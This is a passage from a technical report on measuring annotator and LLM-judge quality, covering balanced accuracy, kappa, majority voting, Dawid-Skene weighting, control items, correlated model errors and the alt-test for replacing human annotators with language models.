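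J does not account for noise, however, and a judge that flags more responses produces noisier estimates. At violation rates close to 8.3%, the first judge's extra noise almost cancels out the advantage of its higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would need only about 2% fewer responses than the second judge to detect a small difference between two models.

Collot and colleagues tested the metrics more broadly by simulating 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with randomly drawn error rates. The researchers used each metric to choose a judge based on items with known labels, then checked whether that judge ranked the models most accurately.

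| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking a judge at random would succeed a third of the time. Accuracy did worst when only 0.5% to 5% of the known items were violations. The size of the lead depends on the simulation's design, which drew recalls and false-alarm rates evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. Few real teams choose among judges that vary so widely. The paper gives different sample sizes in the main text (200 responses per model and 800 known labels) and the appendix (2,000 of each).

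The argument depends on a judge making errors at the same rate for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a clear exception when two judges marked answers to biology questions. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of recalls can then make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting an interval around it.

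### What to use without an answer key

Collot and colleagues object to using kappa, pi or alpha to choose a judge. Those coefficients measure whether two annotators are consistent with each other, but a team with known answers wants to know whether the judge is right. They consider correcting for chance agreement irrelevant to that question. The correction also makes the score depend on prevalence, which can push it towards zero even when the judge handles the rare class well.

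The objection is sound when the correct answers are known. But often there are only two annotators and no reason to treat either one's labels as the answer key, and then per-class recall depends on which annotator is used as the reference. Scored against the reference, the careful labeller has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. If the roles are swapped, the reference labels match 80 of the careful labeller's 170 flags and 810 of their 830 clearances, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.72. Kappa is 0.53 in both directions, which makes it easier to defend when neither annotator has priority.

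An agreement score should not be reported alone. Menzner and Leidner advise also checking how common each label is and how often annotators agree when it is present and when it is absent. Agreement on the rare label uses the same formula as F1, with one annotator in place of the reference. In the AI-harm study, agreement on which summaries were unfactual works out to 0.33.

### How annotators can over-optimise balanced accuracy

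Balanced accuracy removes the reward for a constant answer, but when violations are rare it rewards flagging comments that are probably fine. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) includes a proof that the way to maximise balanced accuracy is to flag every item whose features are at least as common among positive items as among negative ones. By Bayes' rule, that means flagging any comment whose probability of being violating is at or above the prevalence. In the running example the threshold is 10%, so an annotator trying to maximise their score would flag a comment that they think is 88% likely to be fine.

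Suppose 100 of the 830 comments the careful labeller clears are slightly doubtful, and 12 of these are violations. An annotator who also flags these 100 catches 12 more violations than the careful labeller and raises 88 more false alarms. The table compares this over-flagger with the careful labeller and the annotator from the previous section who flags only blatant abuse.

| | Blatant abuse only | Careful | Doubtful ones too |
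|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 60 | 170 | 270 |
| Violations caught (of 100) | 55 | 80 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 47% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| F1 on violating items | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A constant labeller scores zero on kappa and F1, but an annotator still scores higher on both by letting veiled insults through. Doing so sharply lowers balanced accuracy, while flagging nearly twice as many acceptable comments slightly raises it. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows more generally that the best cut-off depends on both the metric and the class proportions.

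None of the three annotators is best for every website. At 10% prevalence, balanced accuracy treats a missed violation as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% as 99 times as bad. Those ratios reflect how common violations are, not how much harm they do. A website that knows roughly how much harm each kind of error does can set its own weights. Otherwise, it can set minimums for both recall on violating comments and the share of flags that are correct, so that annotators can't raise one by giving up the other.

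### When the rare class has only ten items

An estimate of recall is less certain when it is based on fewer items. A random sample of 100 comments will contain about ten violating ones. If an annotator catches eight of ten, their recall is 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 0.49 to 0.94. If they catch 80 of 100 violating comments, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87.

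Ten violations are enough to expose a constant answer of "no violation", because an annotator who catches 80% of violations would almost never miss all ten. They are too few to rank two annotators who are both doing the work. In about 22% of such tests, an annotator who catches 60% of violations in the long run would match or beat one who catches 80%.

The shortage of violating comments also affects balanced accuracy, where each of the ten counts as much as nine acceptable ones. With 10 violating and 90 acceptable comments, the careful labeller's balanced accuracy of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.13, nearly all of it from the violating comments. A sample with 50 of each cuts the margin to about ±0.07 without extra labelling.

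A random sample contains each class roughly in proportion to its prevalence, as in the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Getting 50 violating comments would take about 500 comments at 10% prevalence and 5,000 at 1%. At 1%, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no violating comments, which would leave recall on that class undefined.

Including more rare items on purpose therefore helps. To estimate how often a model's answers are correct, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items per class to see where the judge makes mistakes, then divide the remaining labelling between the classes to make the final interval as narrow as possible. An interval narrower than ten percentage points still takes about 200 human-labelled items if the two classes are equal in size and the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70%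 of incorrect ones, and passes 30% of answers overall.

Adding rare items leaves the expected recall for each class unchanged, as long as the added items are typical of their class. It changes accuracy, kappa and precision, however, so a team that wants those figures for the whole website has to weight the items back to their natural proportions.

Finding typical rare items is the harder part, because nobody knows which comments are violating before someone labels them. A keyword filter will mostly collect blatant abuse, so an annotator who misses every veiled insult will look excellent. Collot and colleagues warn that adding rare items can create an artificial mix, while discarding common ones to balance the set wastes expensive labels. A safer plan is to draw candidates from several sources and also keep a random sample.

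### Matching the metric to the purpose

| Purpose | Main figures | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Catching annotators who give a constant answer | Recall on each class, or balanced accuracy | The number of rare items tested |
| Comparing how often models break a rule | J or balanced accuracy, measured for each model | Intervals, and the share of responses flagged |
| Producing flags that people must review | Recall and precision on violating items | The number of flags per 1,000 items |
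| Comparing two annotators without an answer key | Kappa or alpha | Raw agreement, prevalence, and agreement on the rare label |
| Checking work in which one annotator never used the rare label | The raw counts | Results on control items from the rare class |

AC1 works best as a second metric in the fourth case, when there is separate evidence that both annotators examined the items. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers checking a list of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay unticked, and much of the job is confirming that defects are absent, so agreement on the empty boxes is informative if the engineers looked for each defect.

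Menzner and Leidner also recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results. A team that waits could accurately report either a kappa of 0 or an AC1 of 0.89 for the constant labeller's work.

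## Building the reference label and deciding whose votes count

In the examples so far, the reference label was correct for all 1,000 comments. In practice, some reference labels are wrong, and an annotator who gives the right answer on one of those comments is marked wrong.

### Leave out the annotator's own vote

When an annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, part of their score comes from agreeing with themselves. Suppose three annotators label every comment by flipping a coin. Each matches the majority unless the other two both get the opposite label, which happens a quarter of the time, so each scores 75%. With five annotators the score is 69%, and with nine it is 64%.

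The remedy is to score each annotator against the majority vote of everyone else, called the leave-one-out majority. The Brexit project did this to look for workers who were not reading. An annotator who flips a coin to choose between two labels matches the leave-one-out majority only 50% of the time.

The table shows what happens when a third annotator joins two careful labellers whose mistakes are independent. If the two careful labellers disagree about a comment, that comment has no leave-one-out majority, so the last column excludes it.

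| Third annotator | Own vote included | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Careful labeller | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Constant labeller | 92.7% | 90.9% |

Leaving each annotator's own vote out of the majority lowers the coin-flipper's agreement most, but the constant labeller still ranks first because the same class dominates the other annotators' majority labels. Per-class recall is therefore still needed.

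Leaving one annotator out also works badly with small panels, because the remaining annotators can tie. In this example, a panel of three leaves two, who disagree on 19% of comments. A panel of five leaves four, who tie on about 6%. A panel of four leaves three, who can't tie when there are only two labels.

### Ties

Projects break ties in different ways. In *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate*, a 2024 study of how to merge highlighted passages of text, a word counts only if more than half of the annotators marked it, so an even split excludes the word. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses the majority vote of language models as a stand-in for correct answers, breaks ties alphabetically. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a hash function, which picks an arbitrary label but the same one on every run.

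Breaking ties by alphabetical order would turn every tie in the running example into "acceptable". A fixed rule like this can create a dominant class even when the votes favour neither label, though the rule seems neutral. If two annotators label by coin flip and their ties become "acceptable", 75% of the reference labels are "acceptable", and a labeller who always answers "acceptable" scores 75% against a reference built from random votes.

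Dropping the tied comments avoids that problem, but it removes a larger share of the rare class. Two careful labellers disagree on 32% of violating comments, compared with 18% of acceptable ones, and the violating comments they disagree on are probably the harder ones.

### What voting buys

The next table gives the quality of the merged label when every annotator is a careful labeller, mistakes are independent, and 10% of comments are violating.

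| Panel | Violating comments caught | Acceptable comments cleared | "Violating" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.0% | 90.0% | 53% |
| Two, ties become "violating" | 96.0% | 81.0% | 64% |
| Two, ties become "acceptable" | 64.0% | 99.0% | 12% |
| Three | 89.6% | 97.2% | 22% |
| Five | 94.2% | 99.1% | 8% |
| Nine | 98.0% | 99.9% | 1% |

Three votes are a common choice, and they produce a reference that is 96.4% accurate overall. But about 25 of its roughly 115 "violating" labels are wrong, so an annotator who labelled all 1,000 comments correctly would seem to miss 22% of the violations.

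*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to choose the number of votes. If each vote on an item is wrong with probability *φ*, the number of wrong votes among *n* follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability that more than half are wrong. A project picks the smallest odd *n* that brings this probability below its tolerance. For a tolerance of 5%, it needs three votes when *φ* is 10%, seven when *φ* is 20%, and more than 60 when *φ* is 40%.

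They also prove that adding two votes to an odd number helps only if *φ* is at most one half. Above that, voting makes the label worse. If each annotator has a 40% chance of recognising a particular veiled insult, a majority of three recognises it 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%.

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) points out that a fixed panel size gives easy items too many votes and hard ones too few, because *φ* varies from item to item. A project can save money by starting with two or three votes per item and adding more when those disagree. This doesn't help with items that the first few annotators all get wrong.

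### When annotators make the same mistakes

Suppose three annotators don't know a coded insult that appears in 30 of the 100 violating comments, so all three mark those comments acceptable. Suppose they also label the other 970 comments correctly. The majority vote then has 70 violating comments and 930 acceptable ones, and each annotator matches it on all 1,000 comments.

A fourth annotator who knows the insult and labels all 1,000 comments correctly has an accuracy of 97% against the majority vote, the lowest of the four. This annotator also scores lowest on balanced accuracy (0.98) and kappa (0.81), while the other three score 1.00 on both. The constant labeller's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

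When annotators are less than perfect, agreement with the majority can rank a worse annotator above a better one. An annotator who catches all 30 coded insults and makes 20 mistakes elsewhere is right about 98% of the comments but matches the majority on 95%. Another who misses all 30 and makes 40 mistakes elsewhere is right about 93% but matches the majority on 96%. If the project also docks pay for mismatches, the better annotator has a reason to stop reporting the insult.

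Shared mistakes are a serious problem when the annotators are language models. Kohli had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority vote of 100 people. Given each model's error rates and the difficulty of the items, the majority vote of the nine models should have been right about 94% of the time if the models erred independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent errors. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

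A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into a number of effective votes. For *k* annotators whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an even higher error correlation, 0.96, when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on shares. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, against an expected 64.9% for independent votes.

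Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kind of task. That comparison favors people because the reference is their own majority vote. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake about a pair of sentences, their mistake became the reference label, and any model that avoided it was marked wrong.

Cutting annotation costs can hide shared mistakes further. Liao and colleagues trained a system to predict which votes will end up in the minority and cancel them before anyone does the work. On two sets of road images, it removed over 35% of repeat votes and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The saving is worthwhile if the majority is right, but in the example above, the system would learn to cancel the votes of the one annotator who knows the insult.

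### Weighting votes with the Dawid-Skene model

The usual alternative to counting every vote equally is a statistical model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's habits together:

1. Start with a rough estimate for each item, such as the share of annotators who chose each label.
2. Treating those estimates as correct, work out how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class.
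3. Re-estimate every item. For each possible label, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each annotator would have voted as they did if that label were correct, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three careful labellers and four constant labellers vote on every comment. The majority vote is always "acceptable", whatever the careful labellers do. If the model has estimated everyone's habits correctly, and two careful labellers flag a comment while the third clears it, the product for "violating" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128, and the product for "acceptable" is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability that the comment is violating is then 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0081), or 61%.

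| Careful labellers who flag the comment | Majority of all seven | Dawid-Skene probability of "violating" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptable | 0.1% |
| One | Acceptable | 4% |
| Two | Acceptable | 61% |
| Three | Acceptable | 98% |

The four constant labellers have no effect on the last column because each says "acceptable" with probability 1 whichever label is correct, which multiplies both products by 1. This result depends on the model starting from the vote shares. If it started from the majority labels, it would have no comments labelled as violating to learn from.

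*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models of this general kind against majority voting on four datasets. The choice of method made almost no difference when the annotators were good and the dataset was small. For example, on 800 questions about whether one text implied another, majority voting was 90% accurate and Dawid-Skene was 92% accurate.

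The largest gap came from an online game in which players classified phrases, for instance by whether a phrase referred to something new or something the text had already introduced. A few skilled players and many weak ones supplied the labels. Majority voting was 88% accurate and Dawid-Skene 94%, but their average recall over the four classes differed more, at 0.63 and 0.87, so majority voting was missing many items in the rarer classes.

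Seven players of that game had confessed to spamming, and they almost always chose the most common class, "new". Some of these spammers were right more than 70% of the time, while some of the players known to be good were right only about 60% of the time. Paun and colleagues also checked how well each method measured players' accuracy. Among 19 good players, accuracy against the majority vote correlated at 0.65 with accuracy against the known answers, while accuracy against the Dawid-Skene labels correlated at 0.99.

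*Wisdom of the AI Crowd* nevertheless prefers a simple majority vote because it is easy to explain and needs no tuning. It also cites earlier studies as evidence that majority voting beats Dawid-Skene on panels of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. But in one of those studies, by Paun and colleagues, Dawid-Skene was at least as accurate as the majority vote on all four datasets.

Dawid-Skene needs enough votes from each annotator to learn their habits, and it can overfit when it has few. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the correct label is fixed. If three annotators all marked the same 30 coded insults as acceptable, the model would give that label a probability close to 1, and reweighting their votes couldn't recover the correct label because none of them chose it. On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid-Skene was slightly less accurate than the majority vote (70.7% against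 72.0%), and its largest gain on three other datasets was 0.8 points.

### Control items

For a small part of the work, a project can avoid relying on the majority vote by scoring annotators on control items, whose labels it already knows. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of control items should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. An annotator who labels 1,000 comments would therefore need about 32 control items.

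A random sample of 32 comments would include only about three violating ones. With 16 of each class, the constant labeller catches none of the violating comments, while the careful labeller catches about 13.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that control items should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary items. In their experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, such items were a better guide to annotators' behavior than the traditional check of telling people which answer to select.

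The first requirement limits what control items can measure. In *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021), workers compared the ages of two faces. The 200 control pairs showed people more than 20 years apart in age, so failing one was good evidence that a worker wasn't paying attention, but passing showed little about how well the worker could tell a 34-year-old from a 38-year-old. A moderation project that uses only obvious abuse as control items will have the same problem, and it will miss coded insults unless someone who knows them helps choose the items.

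Control items also add labour costs. The face study used one control pair for every three ordinary ones, so a quarter of the paid judgements produced no new data. Reusing a small pool of control items is cheaper, but *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collude to identify them and take more care over them than over the rest.

### Experts

An expert can review every item and decide its label. Klie and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive but able to produce high-quality data, and note that projects can speed it up by automatically accepting items on which the annotators agree.

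Whether it is safe to send an expert only the comments that split the vote depends on whether labellers make the same mistakes. Three careful labellers with independent mistakes would split on about 291 of the 1,000 comments, and an expert who settled those correctly would leave fewer than two errors in the whole set. If all three miss coded insults, however, the 30 coded insults get unanimous votes and none reaches the expert. The project can catch such errors by also giving the expert a random sample of unanimous comments. If 30 of the 930 comments that everyone marked acceptable are really violating, a sample of 100 has about a 97% chance of including at least one.

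Some projects skip the vote and use one expert's labels as the reference. This is simple and consistent, but it measures quality by agreement with that person. If the expert is no better than the careful labeller, a second careful labeller with independent mistakes would match the expert on 80.6% of comments, while the constant labeller would match on 83.0%. A perfect annotator would match on 89.0%, because scoring 100% would require repeating the expert's mistakes.

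Experts should make fewer mistakes, but they also disagree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists to label texts in their own fields, two on one topic and three on another. Each topic had ten texts on which 13 language models mostly agreed and ten on which they were most divided. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second. For a yes-or-no question, 60% is not far above the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins, so the choice of expert largely determines the reference label on those texts. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, add that the "expert" is often one of the study's own authors.

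### Disagreement that is not error

The disagreement among those experts raises the possibility that some texts have no single correct label, and the rest of Nakamura and colleagues' study supports it. The study's 13 models and three human coders labelled the same texts, drawn from 14 political science papers, using the same written rules. When two of the coders agreed on a text's label, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time in the seven tasks where coders were more reliable, and 81% in the other seven. When the two coders disagreed, those figures fell to 66% and 65%.

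The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that split the coders. In the more reliable tasks, the probability that two randomly drawn model answers would differ averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where the coders disagreed.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity in the texts and the guidelines. When they rewrote one vague set of guidelines with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A project should therefore check whether its guidelines are causing the splits before it chooses a voting rule.

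Kohli found a similar clustering of mistakes and attributed it to the models. Both explanations can be true. Kohli's models had only 2.67 effective votes even on sentence pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, so ambiguity can't account for all of the overlap in their mistakes. But when trained specialists disagree about a text, it is hard to say that the models simply got it wrong. An agreement score can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to read the disputed items.

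Majority voting makes the ambiguity harder to see. When Nakamura and colleagues compared models with the three coders' majority label instead of with each coder separately, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. Taking a majority of the models instead raised it by 0.07. They caution that the merged labels are not necessarily more accurate, because the vote may have overruled an equally defensible minority reading.

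The same annotators may also be outvoted repeatedly. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority on eight tasks. On Reddit comments labelled for emotion, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on disgust. On a sentiment task, about a third of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

The kappa paradox may explain part of this. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that only 1.6% to 4.0% of the labels for each emotion in the same dataset were positive. At that prevalence, even the careful labeller of the running example would have a kappa between 0.18 and 0.34. Some of the 27 may have seen disgust differently from the majority, and others may have been careless or unlucky with a rare label.

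In the sentiment data, white annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The gap was small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), and the differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Still, a project that dropped everyone below a fixed level of agreement would tend to drop a larger share of Black annotators than of white annotators, and the next majority vote would reflect Black annotators' views even less.

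### Keeping the annotators separate

Davani and colleagues trained a model on each annotator's votes instead of merging them first. The model predicts how each annotator would label a text, using one shared network with a separate output for each person. They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels per post. To get a single label for a post, they took the majority of the predicted votes. This matched the real majority better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3. Their model took 22 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took 20.

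One possible reason is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If one panel finds a phrase offensive and another doesn't, two posts with that phrase will get opposite labels, even though every annotator has applied a steady standard. The result was less clear on the six emotions. The separate outputs did better on two, or on four after Davani and colleagues kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, and the score ranges largely overlapped. Some annotators had given hardly any positive labels for the model to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree, which gives each output more data.

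A project that keeps minority views still has to catch annotators who aren't reading the items. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) judge annotators by their self-consistency. They show a language model ten of an annotator's labels, ask it to predict the rest, and remove the annotator if the predictions are poor. One annotator they flagged had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and an obscene comment as fine. On two sets of offensive comments, the remaining labels were easier to predict than those left by a method that removes outliers. For Democrats in one set, the F1 score was 0.616, compared with 0.449 for the outlier method.

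Some of that gain is built into the test, since removing annotators whose labels a language model can't predict leaves labels that it can. A bigger weakness for this report's purposes is that the method rewards consistency, so someone who marked every comment offensive could get a perfect score. A project would need to combine the method with control items from both classes.

### Scoring against the full set of votes

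Suppose 60 of 100 people mark a comment acceptable and 40 mark it violating. Exact matching with the majority gives an annotator one point for "acceptable" and none for "violating". A partial-credit rule instead gives the share of people who chose the same label, so "acceptable" scores 0.60 and "violating" scores 0.40. Under this rule, an annotator who disagrees with the majority scores only 0.20 less than one who agrees, but the gap grows to 0.98 when 99 of the 100 people choose the same label.

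The constant labeller still scores higher than a careful one under this rule. Averaged over many comments, the rule measures how often an annotator would match another annotator picked at random. If everyone else is a careful labeller, the constant labeller scores 83.0% and another careful labeller scores 80.6%, the same figures as against a single imperfect expert.

The full set of votes is more useful for scoring a model that gives probabilities. The penalty can be the squared difference between the model's probability and the share of people who chose "violating". For the comment above, a model that gives 40% has no penalty, one that gives 0% has a penalty of 0.16, and one that gives 100% has a penalty of 0.36. The model should be compared with a constant answer here too. If 80% of people flag each violating comment and 10% flag each acceptable one, answering 17% every time gives an average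 penalty of 0.044, and a useful model needs a lower penalty than that.

Reliably estimating the share of people who would flag a comment takes many votes. If the true share is 40%, the share in a sample of three has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 100 votes per comment, the error falls to five points, but labelling 1,000 comments then takes 100,000 votes. The share mixes careless clicks with sincere disagreement. It also doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time, which is why Prabhakaran and colleagues want projects to release each annotator's labels, preferably without names.

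A project that only needs to estimate how common something is can leave ambiguous items unresolved. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting them all as negative, then all as positive, and reporting the range. If 80 of 1,000 comments are clear violations and another 50 are ambiguous, prevalence is between 8% and 13%.

### When a decision needs one label

A website must either remove a comment or keep it, so it needs a single label even when annotators disagree. A person whose comment is removed is also entitled to a definite answer. A single label also makes sense when a question has a factual answer, such as whether a comment contains a phone number, because a dissenting vote is almost certainly a mistake.

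A project that needs one final label can still keep the votes separate until the last step, as Davani and colleagues recommend. This lets the project send doubtful cases to a moderator. On the hate speech posts, the variance of their model's predicted votes averaged 0.049 when the model's label matched the majority and 0.170 when it didn't, out of a possible 0.25.

Waiting also lets the project choose its own cut-off. Under a majority vote, a comment is removed when more than half of the annotators flag it, which makes sense if a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally harmful. Suppose a website considers a missed violation three times as bad as a wrongful removal, and treats the share of flags as the probability that a comment is violating. It should then remove any comment that more than 25% of annotators flag. That includes the comment that 40 of 100 people flagged, which would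 be labeled acceptable under a majority vote.

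## Testing whether a language model can replace a human annotator

Language models label text much faster and more cheaply than people do, so researchers who have paid a few people to label a sample often want to know whether a model could label the rest. They usually measure the model's accuracy against the annotators' majority vote. That number is hard to judge by itself, because individual annotators don't always match the majority either, and how often they do varies from task to task.

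In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alt-test, which compares a model with each person it might replace. They tried it with six models on ten datasets. GPT-4o passed on one dataset where it matched the majority vote on only 38% of items, and failed on another where it matched on 68%. Two people agreed with each other 33% of the time on the first dataset and 66% on the second.

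The alt-test has a weakness too. It gives the model credit for ties, and an annotator who always gives the same answer can tie often.

### The test step by step

At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels those items too. The test then runs as follows:

1. Leave one person out. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out person. For ratings, use the distance from the remaining people's ratings instead.
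2. Give the model a point if it did at least as well as the left-out person on that item. Give the person a point if they did at least as well as the model. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all the items. The model's average is its advantage probability over that person, meaning how often it was as good or better.
4. Subtract a margin, *ε*, from the person's average, to reflect the fact that people cost more.
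5. Check with a *t*-test whether the model's average is significantly higher than the person's reduced average. If *d* is the person's average minus the model's, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across *n* items, then *t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*). A large negative value favours the model.
6. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several related tests. With three people, the model beats all of them only if every *p*-value is below about 0.027, instead of the usual 0.05.
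7. Work out the winning rate, which is the share of people the model beats. The model passes if this is at least one half.

Suppose three people label a comment "violating", "violating" and "acceptable", and the model labels it "violating". If the test leaves out the first person, the model and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie. If it leaves out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model wins.

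To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues average the advantage probability over all the human annotators. They prefer this average to the winning rate, which can take only four values when there are three annotators. But the winning rate shows what share of the annotators a model beats, which an average can hide. For example, a model that scores 70 on an exam beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it beats only one of the three.

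### Choosing the margin and the people

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The models they examined passed on almost every dataset with margins above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with margins below 0.05. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), which tested models that judge images, two models passed against one group of three annotators at a margin of 0.15, and seven passed at 0.20. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

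Some studies allow no margin. *LEXam* (2025) did so when it compared a panel of language models with three legal experts who graded exam answers from 0 to 10, and the panel beat all three. The experts' grades differed from one another by nearly two points on average, which may have made them easier to beat.

A model looks better when the human annotators are less consistent, because a left-out annotator who often disagrees with the others is easier to beat. *It's Not What the Image Shows* found that the same model had a higher advantage probability against the group whose members agreed less with one another. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators so that a model passes the test. They recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree, and using a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

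### Why copying the majority vote is the best strategy

Calderon and colleagues prove that if a model always gives the majority label of all the annotators, including the one the test leaves out, its advantage probability is 1, the highest possible.

The proof goes item by item. If the left-out person chose the majority label, they tie with the model, which also gave that label. If the person chose something else, the majority label had at least as many votes as theirs. Leaving the person out removes a vote only from their own label, so the model matches more of the remaining people than the person does and wins. The model therefore never loses, whichever person is left out. The same reasoning works for ratings, with the average rating in place of the majority label.

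The advantage probability is therefore higher for a model that shares the annotators' mistakes, as is accuracy against the majority vote. The three annotators from the previous section all miss the same 30 coded insults in 1,000 comments. Compared with them, a model that labels every comment correctly has an advantage probability of 0.97, while one that makes the same 30 mistakes has 1.00, and both would pass the test.

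Advantage probability and accuracy against the majority vote usually rank models in much the same order. On the five datasets with a fixed list of labels, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.92 (Kendall's tau). The alt-test's main contribution is therefore the comparison with individual people.

### How a constant answer passes

Suppose three experts rate 100 summaries from 1 to 5 and agree on all of them, giving 90 summaries a 5 and 10 a 2. A model gives every summary a 5 regardless of its content.

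On the 90 good summaries, the model ties with whichever expert is left out, so both get a point. On the 10 bad ones, only the expert gets a point. The model's advantage probability is 0.90 and the expert's average is 1.00, so the model trails by 0.10. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.30. At the recommended margin of 0.2 for experts,

*t* = (0.10 − 0.20) / (0.30 / √100) ≈ −3.3.

The model beats all three experts and passes with a winning rate of 1. Its accuracy against the majority vote is also 0.90, so reporting that would not reveal the problem either.

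With a margin of 0.15, *t* is about −1.7 and the model fails. On 200 summaries with the same proportions, *t* would be about −2.4 and the model would pass at that margin. When the human annotators all agree, a model that always chooses the dominant class scores below them by the share of items outside that class. If that share is smaller than the margin, such a model will pass once there are enough items.

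Disagreement among real annotators can further help a constant labeller, which gives every comment the same label. The next table uses the earlier example of a website where 10% of comments are violating. Three careful labellers play the role of the human annotators, and the candidate to replace one of them is either the constant labeller or a fourth careful labeller. The figures are averages per 100 comments.

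| | Constant labeller as candidate | Careful labeller as candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Left-out person wins | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Tie | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Advantage probability | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The constant labeller wins when only the left-out person flags a comment and loses when all three people do. The first case is more common, so the constant labeller wins more often than it loses. At a margin of 0.1, *t* is about −3.5 for the constant labeller and −2.5 for the careful one, so on average both pass and the constant labeller passes more easily.

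An easy precaution is to run the same test on a hypothetical model that always gives the most common label. If that model passes, passing is no evidence that a real model can tell the items apart.

### Weighting the rare class

Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and propose inverse probability weighting to fix it. They class each item by its leave-one-out majority label and weight it by the total number of items divided by the number in its class.

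In the example with 100 summaries, each summary rated 5 has a weight of 100/90, or 1.11, and each summary rated 2 has a weight of 100/10, or 10. Both classes therefore have a total weight of 100. The model gets full credit for the first class and none for the second:

weighted advantage probability = (100 × 1 + 100 × 0) / 200 = 0.5.

The experts' weighted average is still 1.00. The model now trails by 0.5, more than the margin of 0.2, so it fails. When the experts agree on every item, as they do here, the weighted advantage probability equals balanced accuracy.

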